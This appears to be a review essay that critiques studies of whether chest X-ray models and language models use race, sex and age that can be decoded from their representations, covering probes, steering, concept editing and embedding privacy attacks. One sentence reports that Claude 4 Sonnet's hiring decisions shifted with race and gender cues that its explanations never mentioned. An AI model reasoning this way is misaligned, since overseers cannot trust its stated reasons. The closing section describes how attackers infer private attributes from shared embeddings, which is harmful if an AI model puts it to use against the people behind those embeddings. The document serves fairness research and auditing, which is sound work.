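Gichoya and colleagues also had more direct evidence. They froze a disease model, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race, which is the same as fitting a linear probe. The new layer predicted race successfully even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this test cannot show whether the disease model uses race.

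They explain why with an example in which one task is to separate blue objects from orange ones and the other is to separate crosses from circles. A network represents each object with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and there are three scenarios:

- In scenario A, colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs only x₁, from which a probe cannot read shape.
- In scenario B, both tasks need both numbers but combine them differently. For example, colour might depend on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂. A probe can read shape perfectly, although shape is no help in judging colour.
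- In scenario C, nearly all the crosses are blue and nearly all the circles are orange, so solving one task largely solves the other.

The probe fails in A and succeeds in B and C, but shape is likely to affect the colour decision only in C. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to "a diagnostic test that has 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". Sensitivity is 100% only for a probe placed just before a linear output layer.

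They then ran the test on four versions of a DenseNet-121. The table gives the AUROC on CheXpert for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| What the network had been trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

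The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to recognise race in order to diagnose disease. Yet its scores are within about a point of the disease model's. The disease model started from weights trained on photographs, so the first and third rows in effect show the same network after and before its medical training, which made race hardly any easier to decode. A network trained on disease, sex and race together did much better, with an average AUROC about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex. Evidently the disease model could have made race much easier to decode, but training on disease did little to encourage this.

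This is good evidence against the claim that disease models learn to extract race. It is weaker evidence about whether they use it, because a model could rely on race information that was already there.

Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, made a similar comparison for mammograms. Their networks sorted images into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Race could have served as a shortcut, because 15% of the Asian women's test images were in the densest category, compared with 4% of the Black women's. A network trained to predict whether a woman was Black or White reached an AUROC of 0.95. Probes on the density networks reached 0.81 for the network trained only on Black women, 0.83 for the one trained only on White women, and 0.79 for the one trained on both. The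 third network's score was the lowest, though one would expect it to be the highest if that network had learned to distinguish the two groups.

The density networks were also about equally accurate for all groups, at 80% to 83%. This included Asian women, whose images were not used to train any of the networks. Khara and colleagues take these results as reason to be confident that the networks do not use race. But equal accuracy does not show whether a network uses race, because a network that overestimated density in one group and underestimated it in another could be equally accurate in both.

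### Differences between models and differences between patients

If disease models don't use race, their errors must differ between racial groups for another reason. Glocker and colleagues suspected that the cause was other differences between the test patients. In CheXpert, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than patients in the other groups, and 33% of their X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 41% for White patients. Younger patients may have milder or less typical disease, which any model would miss more often.

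To remove such differences, they resampled the test set. They drew X-rays at random, with replacement, to build a new test set in which the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. The model itself did not change. They chose one threshold for all patients that gave a false-positive rate of 20% overall. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. These are the results for Black patients:

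| | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": false positives | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion: cases detected | 71% | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Pleural effusion: false positives | 16% | 18% | 15% | 16% |

After resampling, the excess of missed disease for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. Resampling should not have removed the effect if the model had simply added something to every Black patient's score. But for pleural effusion, the model still detected 78% of cases in Black patients, compared with 85% in White patients. Training on one hospital's data and testing on the other's gave similar differences, which also suggests that much of the pattern comes from the test patients.

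Resampling can balance only recorded attributes, and it cannot correct wrong labels. If doctors had systematically missed a disease in one group, the model would have been trained on their mistakes, and those mistakes would count as correct answers in the test set.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for race in the disease model with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which representations vary most. The first direction separated patients by disease. The plots showed no clear pattern for race or sex, but younger patients clustered near "no finding". When they trained a network on disease, sex and race together, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This network detected disease about as well as the disease model. They took this as a sign of scenario B, in which the model can keep the attributes separate from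 the diagnosis. In statistical tests, however, the disease model's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients, and Glocker and colleagues acknowledged that a visual check could miss weak associations.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found no clear pattern for sex, race or age in PCA plots from six models trained on X-rays and radiology reports. Yet linear probes on the same models reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 for sex and 0.82 for race. This shows a serious limitation of PCA, which can miss an attribute that accounts for little of the total variation even if a probe can read it easily.

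The same research group later published evidence for the other side. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data as a starting point for many tasks. The study compared the model's representations between sexes and between racial groups along the three PCA directions most related to disease. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed significant differences, compared with four of 12 for the group's earlier disease model. Performance gaps between patient groups were also larger. For pleural effusion, classifiers built on the foundation model did 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients than their average across groups. But the foundation model was also less accurate overall, and with only two models to compare, it is hard to tell whether the attributes in its representations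 caused the larger gaps.

### Fairness gaps across many models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They froze each network and fitted a logistic regression probe to its last representation.

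They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the more dangerous kind of error. For "no finding" this was calling an ill patient healthy, and for the other tasks it was missing the disease. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was as large as 30 percentage points. Across models trained for the same task, the gap tended to be larger when the probe did better:

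| Task | Attribute | Correlation between probe AUROC and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The correlations are strong, but the reported p-values imply that each is based on only about 24 to 34 models, not thousands. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode an attribute without using it to make predictions, but they still conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. A third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, older patients have more disease, so a network that separates ill from healthy patients more sharply could make age easier to decode and also widen the gap in error rates between age groups at a shared threshold.

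Their experiments with training methods are closer to a test of cause and effect. One method, DANN, uses an adversary to make the group harder to decode. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training missed the condition about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. DANN closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. So did GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups on which the network does badly and is not designed to hide the attribute. Since both methods retrain the whole network, their success doesn't show that the original network's use of age caused the gap. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match the actual rates of disease.

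Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five collections from other institutions. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. For pleural effusion, the correlation between the fairness gap by age in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps by sex and race combined was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of 16 combinations of task and attribute.

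This creates a problem for a developer who has to choose a network without data from the hospitals that will use it. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston led to larger average gaps elsewhere than choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to decode. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at the new hospitals. The p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they seem to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap estimates for each option. Such p-values shrink with more bootstrap samples, so they greatly overstate the evidence from 42 combinations. Still, the result is a practical reason for developers to measure decodability, even if they can't tell whether a network uses the attribute. One possible explanation is that the link between an attribute and disease varies between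 hospitals, so a network that relies on it will make different errors when the link changes.

### Removing attributes from foundation models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured decodability, dependence and subgroup gaps in the same models. They used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR and recorded 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index, and 20 medical conditions from hospital records. For each of six frozen models, they trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. None of the six models had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, and most had not been trained on any chest X-rays.

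To measure dependence, they subtracted the part of the representations that the attribute predicts (residualisation), trained a new classifier on what was left, and recorded the drop in AUROC. This gave 24 × 10 × 6 = 1,440 measurements. The table shows averages for selected attributes.

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Typical odds ratio with the findings | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
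| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 1.42 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | under 0.001 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | 1.12 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to decode, and removing it had the largest effect. A probe explained 56% of the variation in age, and removing age lowered performance by 0.012.

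The odds ratio predicted these effects much better than the probe score did. If 60% of patients with heart failure have fluid in the lungs, their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If 20% of other patients have it, their odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6. The table averages the odds ratio over the ten findings and ignores the direction of the association, so a ratio of 0.5 counts as 2. The size of the odds ratio explained 51% of the variation in dependence. For the attributes with only two values, adding the probe score explained less than one percentage point more. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same in all six models, which suggests that the ranking reflects the patients more than the networks.

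The relationship did not always generalise. When Kim and colleagues predicted each finding's results from those of the other nine, they did better than a constant guess for only six of the ten. They therefore recommend that a hospital calculate odds ratios from its own patients and use them to decide which attributes to examine first.

The racial gap for each classifier is the difference between its highest and lowest AUROC when calculated separately for White, Black, Asian and other patients. The average gap was 0.069 across nine models (the six main ones and three trained on related data). In the six main models, removing race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. In a separate test, removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026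 but left the average gaps between sexes and between age groups unchanged.

Kim and colleagues conclude that decodability, dependence and subgroup gaps are separable. They attribute the racial gap mainly to differences between groups in how findings look and how common they are, rather than to a direct path from race to the prediction.

### Does a small drop mean that race is unused?

The study gives strong evidence that an attribute's probe score poorly predicts how much removing the attribute will affect accuracy. It gives much weaker evidence that the original classifiers did not use race, partly because Kim and colleagues retrained them after each removal. Removing heart failure still lowered accuracy after retraining, but the tiny drop from removing race shows only that the task can be done almost as well without race.

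AUROC is also not very sensitive to the use of a weak predictor. Suppose a classifier without race has an AUROC of 0.76, a fifth of patients are Black, and being Black multiplies the odds of a finding by 1.27, whatever else the image shows. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, making the best possible use of race would raise the AUROC by only about 0.001, but it would raise a Black patient's estimated risk from 40% to 46%. Kim and colleagues measured a drop of 0.0015, which is at least as large as the gain calculated here. The drop is small because race is only weakly associated with the findings, so it does not show that the classifiers ignored race.

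The small change in the racial gap, from 0.071 to 0.070, is even less informative. Residualising on race subtracts the same vector from every member of a racial group. If the classifier is linear and stays the same, every member's score shifts by the same amount. This preserves the order of patients within the group, so the group's AUROC cannot change. The change in the gap can only have come from retraining.

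This test misses the use of a in the pneumonia network with head t + 0.5a. Suppose two members of the group with a = 1 are a healthy patient with t = 0.6 and an ill one with t = 0.9. Their totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so the network flags both at a threshold of 1. Without a, the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, and it flags neither. The ill patient ranks above the healthy one in both cases, so the group's AUROC is 1 before and after the removal, even though both diagnoses change. Keeping the original classifier and counting the changed diagnoses would reveal this kind of use.

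Kim and colleagues note that they measured only linear use. After removal, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes scored on the original representations. Their linear disease classifiers couldn't use this remaining information directly, but a nonlinear classifier could. When they removed five of the attributes with a nonlinear method as a check, heart failure and age still had the largest effects and sex and race the smallest, about a fifth of the effect of heart failure.

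The results may also not apply to the models that hospitals use. Kim and colleagues kept the networks frozen, but developers usually fine-tune them, which could change what a network represents and what it uses. In the one network they fine-tuned, the representations became much more concentrated in a few directions, but they did not test whether its dependence on race or sex changed. The main data come from one hospital, and 60.5% of the images came from portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move. A smaller check on data from Stanford also found a near-zero drop for race and a persistent gap between racial groups, but it could not test the results for medical conditions because those data lack the necessary records.

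### Ranking patients and choosing a threshold

The racial gap of 0.069 may be partly due to chance. Each group's AUROC is an estimate, so the difference between the best and worst of four groups would be positive even if the model worked equally well for all of them. If all four had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.034, the average difference between the highest and lowest would be 0.07. Kim and colleagues point out that the confidence interval for the gap, 0.027 to 0.183, excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap because such a difference can never be negative. They also report that the groups' AUROCs, averaged over models and findings, were all between 0.752 and 0.767, and accept that chance contributes to the gap.

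In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 linear classifiers, each built on one of nine frozen networks, on chest X-rays from two hospitals (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert). They resampled patients to account for chance. No classifier's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups within either hospital. But with one threshold for all patients, false-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

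Such differences arise when a classifier ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. The classifier might be using race, or it might be responding to age, other illnesses or the way the X-ray was taken. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with a network with random weights, so the pattern can occur even when the network has learned nothing about race. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

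The choice of measure may help explain why removing attributes has had different effects in different studies. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from three frozen networks and tested classifiers on CheXpert. They measured how often a classifier labelled ill patients healthy at a fixed threshold, and erasure reduced the gaps in this rate between age groups. Kim and colleagues found no such improvement when they removed age and two heart conditions, but they measured gaps in AUROC. The studies also differ in their data and in what they removed, so the measure may not fully explain the difference. Age is also the demographic attribute most likely to show an effect, because it had the largest effect on accuracy of the four attributes that Kim and colleagues tested.

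## Do language models use the demographic attributes found inside them?

Researchers can change only the name on a job or loan application, whereas no one can change only the patient's race in an X-ray. They can therefore compare a language model's decisions on matched applications and then alter the same model's representations. Some models treat matched applicants alike even though they represent them differently, while others change their decisions when the name changes.

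### Equal mortgage decisions, different representations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, as a mortgage underwriter. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name associated with White Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. The software restricted the model to two answers, A for approval and B for denial.

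The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions on only 22 pairs, favoring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. These counts give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which rules out a large gap for applications like these. The margin, which is the model's raw score for "approve" minus its raw score for "deny", can reveal small changes in preference that a yes-or-no decision hides, but it showed no significant difference either.

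The representations did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the representation of the White-name version from that of the Black-name version and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference, δ, grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal without using it in its decisions, and that the final layer acts as a fail-safe.

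δ grew in absolute terms, but it was about 1% of the size of an individual representation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The whole representation had evidently grown too, as is common in transformers. The drop at the end may also reflect a change in scale, if the software applied an extra normalisation to the last layer, as Jiang found for one family of models.

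### Can strong steering reveal a hidden bias?

To test whether the difference affects decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model by adding λδ to its representations. Setting λ = 1 moves the average White-name representation to the average Black-name one, and a negative λ moves representations the other way. They tried strengths up to 40 on 100 pairs. Before steering, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

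| Name on the application | Original decision | Steered towards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approved | Black-associated names | Nearly all become denials at λ = 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated | Approved | White-associated names | Much weaker effect |
| White-associated | Denied | Black-associated names | Much weaker effect |
| Black-associated | Denied | White-associated names | Much weaker effect |

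They describe this as an asymmetric bias that an audit of the model's decisions would miss. But much of the asymmetry would appear even if the direction had the same effect on every application. If moving towards Black-associated names always lowered the margin and moving the other way raised it by the same amount, approved White-name applications would become denials, approved Black-name applications would stay approved, and denied White-name applications would stay denied. Only the last row is surprising, because raising the margin of denied Black-name applications should turn some of them into approvals. Perhaps the denied applications were further from the threshold. If approved applications had margins of about +1 and denied ones about −4, a change of 2 would reverse all the approvals and none of the denials.

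The strength of the steering is a bigger problem. Since δ is about 1% of the size of a representation at layer 24, λ = 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the representation. No change of name shifts a representation that far, and such a large shift can activate parts of a model that are inactive on real inputs. Even if the effect is proportional to λ, an ordinary change of name would have little effect. If λ = 40 is just enough to bring an application's margin from 4 to 0, a change of name would lower it by 0.1, which would rarely change a decision. The model could therefore treat the two groups almost equally without suppressing anything.

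The steering results therefore show that this direction can affect mortgage decisions. The matched pairs are better evidence of whether it does so in normal use, and they suggest that any effect is tiny.

Tripathy and Buckmann used a placebo test to check whether δ is just noise, calculating the difference between pairs of names from the same racial group. These placebo vectors were much shorter than δ, so the model evidently distinguishes the two groups more than it distinguishes names in general. The placebo vectors also reversed far fewer decisions, but this result is harder to interpret because multiplying a shorter vector by the same λ produces a smaller intervention.

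The other reply concerns the late layers, where δ is longest but steering has little effect. They took δ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where λ = 10 was enough to reverse every approval. But a lower λ does not necessarily mean a smaller intervention, because the layer 46 vector is much longer. If it is ten times as long as layer 24's own δ, adding it with λ = 10 changes the activations by as much as adding layer 24's δ with λ = 100. A fairer comparison would scale all the vectors to the same length and include random ones.

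Two other open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the groups equally in the matched pairs. Steering reversed decisions in Qwen too, but there it worked best on approved applications with Black-associated names. If strong steering exposed a prejudice that models absorb from their training text, its effect should have the same direction in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half at the layers where steering had an effect, a sign that the model was no longer doing the task coherently. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing the instructions or fine-tuning Gemma slightly could make it treat the two groups differently.

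### Hiring decisions that change with the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences without any steering. They gave commercial and open models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the four open models chose to interview matched Black and White candidates at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

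They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in one company's description was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed it.

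To test whether race and gender information in the representations caused these gaps, Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing. They took a separate set of artificial prompts, averaged the representations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After adjusting for how much each number in the representation normally varies, they used the result as a direction. The edit sets every representation's component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. For example, if the averages are 3 and 5, components of 2.9 and 5.2 both become 4. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

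With the edit, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. This is much better evidence of use than the mortgage steering, because the gaps existed beforehand, the edit moved each component to a value between the two groups' normal averages, and the model kept its original output layer.

Editing every layer can still change other things. The table shows the share of candidates each model chose to interview when given the realistic prompts, and the change in its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

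| Model | Interviewed before the edit | Interviewed after the edit | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |

Gemma-2 27B is the clearest case, because the gap shrank while almost everything else stayed the same. In Gemma-3 12B, the interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain a rise this large. If the racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points and the edit had raised every group's interview rate to that of the most favoured group, the average rate would have risen by only about 12 points. The edit must have affected something else in this model, and that other effect could account for part of the fall in its gap.

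A test with college names suggests that the directions represent more than first names. The researchers replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the same edit greatly reduced this preference. College names can also signal prestige or region, but an edit built from unrelated prompts about race would be unlikely to remove the effects of those signals.

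None of this was visible in the models' written reasoning. In one setting, changing the demographic cues reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in its explanations.

### Does a lower score for competence change the answer?

A model might also use race or gender indirectly, by treating some people as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another that a novice might say, and took the difference between the average representations of the two sets. Call this difference e. The expertise score of a prompt is how far its representation h lies along e:

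E = h·e / ‖e‖

They then asked 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. They followed each question with a statement such as "For reference, I'm a woman", sometimes including the person's occupation. They measured E before the model answered, then measured the answer's reading level with formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Steering along e raised the reading level and steering against e lowered it, so the direction can affect how the model writes.

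E also varied with race and gender. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had higher scores for users who said they were Black or Hispanic. But the reading level hardly changed with race or gender. It did change with income, which suggests that the measure could detect some differences.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias, but their evidence for race and gender is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the caption to their main results, they report that differences between gender and racial groups were not significant, without specifying whether they mean the scores, the reading levels or both. Reading level is also a narrow measure, because two answers can be equally hard to read and still give different advice.

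They repeated the analysis on a hiring task with 111 of the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Gemma-2-9B accepted between 76.6% and 80.2% of candidates in each of four groups defined by race and gender, and the groups' average expertise scores were between 67.0 and 67.3. Neither the acceptance rates nor the scores differed significantly between groups, yet the main text describes the internal signals as differing. The sample is small enough that each hiring rate has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so the analysis could easily miss a gap of a few points. Comparing the decisions résumé by résumé would give a more precise estimate.

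The hiring task also shows how steering can mislead. Steering Llama-3-8B against e cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, but without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Ordinary differences in the score therefore did not explain the model's decisions.

### Inferences from stereotyped topics

Users sometimes talk about things that people associate with a demographic group without mentioning the group itself. Chen and colleagues' conversations mixed such stereotypes with other cues to the user's identity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated stereotypes from other cues by using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The user's introduction either stated a demographic group or did not, and the next six turns were about neutral or stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character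 traits. The researchers trained linear probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" class for those that mentioned no group.

In conversations where the user's group was not stated, stereotyped topics had a large effect on the probes' classifications. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0% to 24.6%. But when the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question about another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

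Indirect questions gave a different result. When a user had discussed stereotypically Asian topics and then asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Effects like this were significant for some groups and models, and sometimes occurred even when users had stated their gender. When these users then discussed topics stereotypical of another gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned that other gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

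The conversation affected the model's answers, but this doesn't establish that the model inferred the user's race and used it, because earlier talk of Asian food could lead directly to a story about Asian food. The probe's results don't establish it either. The probe was trained on explicit introductions such as "I am Asian", and a conversation about miso soup might resemble them only because both contain words related to Asia. On Gemma, the probe's output also became increasingly erratic during neutral conversations.

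When users had stated their group, Neplenbroek and colleagues could counteract the stereotypes by using the probes to steer the models towards that group. When users had not stated their group, steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions. Steering in that direction evidently did not remove whatever the stereotyped topics had changed.

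### Race spread over many neurons

These edits are difficult partly because race does not seem to have a single location in a model. Tripathy and Buckmann could not find race-related features in Gemma with sparse autoencoders. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, instead looked for individual neurons linked to race in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the representation, scaled by its activation. They trained linear probes for race and searched the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in similar directions to the probes' weights.

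In Llama, one of the neurons they found promoted words for Chinese places and another promoted Chinese surnames. Other neurons promoted explicit racial labels, languages or offensive stereotypes. The kinds of neurons differed between models.

Hu and colleagues then gave the models sentences from clinical notes with indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country of origin, and asked them to choose the patient's race. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. In the misclassified cases, the researchers made the relevant neurons strongly suppress the words they usually promote, by multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5. Changing neurons linked to explicit racial labels corrected about 80% of the errors in Llama, 75% in Mistral and all of them in Qwen. Changing neurons linked to countries and languages had less effect, even in Llama, where those neurons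 were more active than the ones linked to racial labels.

This is good evidence that the neurons can affect which racial label a model chooses. But the task was to name the patient's race, so the model had to use information about race. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" should make that answer less likely. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment.

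### The same model in different tasks

Whether a language model uses race depends on the task, the prompt and the model. Gemma-3 12B, which several groups have tested, showed almost no racial gap in mortgage decisions but was one of the models that favoured Black candidates in the realistic hiring prompts. Strong steering towards Black-associated names made it deny mortgages, so that experiment would have been a poor guide to which group it favours in hiring.

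Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this model and six others on three kinds of decision. Another language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers looked for attributes that changed the tested model's decisions but that it rarely cited in its reasoning. In hiring, Gemma-3 12B accepted candidates 3.3 percentage points more often when their names were associated with African Americans. In university admissions, it accepted applicants 5.8 points less often when their names sounded White.

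The method found no hidden effect of race on Gemma-3 12B's loan decisions, but race may still have had an effect. The method excludes attributes that a model often cites, and it excluded ethnicity for this reason. In the same task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute, although Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to filter out many of the flawed ones.

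The prompt can matter as much as the task. When Karvonen and Marks added a company description to the prompt, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate can make its decisions depend more on the applicant's name. The study gave Gemma 2B Instruct invented university applications with Asian, Black, Latino or White names. For each set of qualifications, it took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions and multiplied it by 100. This gives 0 if all four decisions are the same, about 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. The average was 13.5, so the decision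 depended on the name for roughly 27% to 31% of the sets of qualifications. Adding the instruction raised the average to 19.6 and cut the admission rate by 25 percentage points.

This model favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, unlike the larger models in the other hiring and admissions studies. The direction of the bias also varies by attribute. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations, and reports an advantage for women and Black candidates but a penalty for disabled ones. Alignment training, which is meant to make models follow human instructions and values, shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and those of race and gender towards higher odds.

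Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the model uses race without exaggerating the signal. They used distributed alignment search to find a part of the representation that, when swapped between two applicants, would change the decision as if their names had been swapped. Every value inserted in these swaps came from a real run of the model. Replacing each applicant's values in this part with the average over many applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, which suggests that the original decisions depended on it. However, the part covers 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the search selected it for reproducing the effect of swapping names, so it may contain more than race.

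Editing the part found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But rewording the admissions prompt, or stating the applicant's race outright, could make the edit fail. So an auditor who finds the relevant directions with one prompt can't assume that the model uses the same ones when the wording changes.

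## Does a decodable attribute matter if the model does not use it?

A pneumonia model might not use race and still produce representations that let someone infer a patient's race. A developer could also build a new classifier that uses the race information in those representations. Removing that information may help prevent both, but it can also make decisions less fair.

### Inferring attributes from embeddings

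Hospitals and companies often store or share embeddings in place of the original images or text. Anyone who has the embeddings and some labelled examples from the same network can train a probe to predict an attribute such as race. A successful probe does harm even if the model doesn't use the attribute, so some of the usual objections to a high score don't apply. It doesn't matter whether the probe detects race or a correlate of race, or whether a word count on the original text would have worked as well, because the attacker doesn't have that text. It still matters whether the score came from luck or data leakage, because the attack has to work on new people.

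Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tested how few labels an attacker needs to infer who wrote a sentence from its embedding. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences by each of 100 to 800 book authors, then used it to predict who had written other sentences. With the most revealing embeddings, it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods that work from the text itself. The networks that produced these embeddings had learned to give neighbouring sentences similar embeddings, and neighbouring sentences usually have the same author. Such embeddings can make it much easier to infer an attribute with few labels.

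Some attacks need no labels. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) embedded each possible answer, such as each nationality, and chose the one whose embedding was most similar to that of the text. They report high accuracy for private facts mentioned in the texts, including birthdays and criminal charges.

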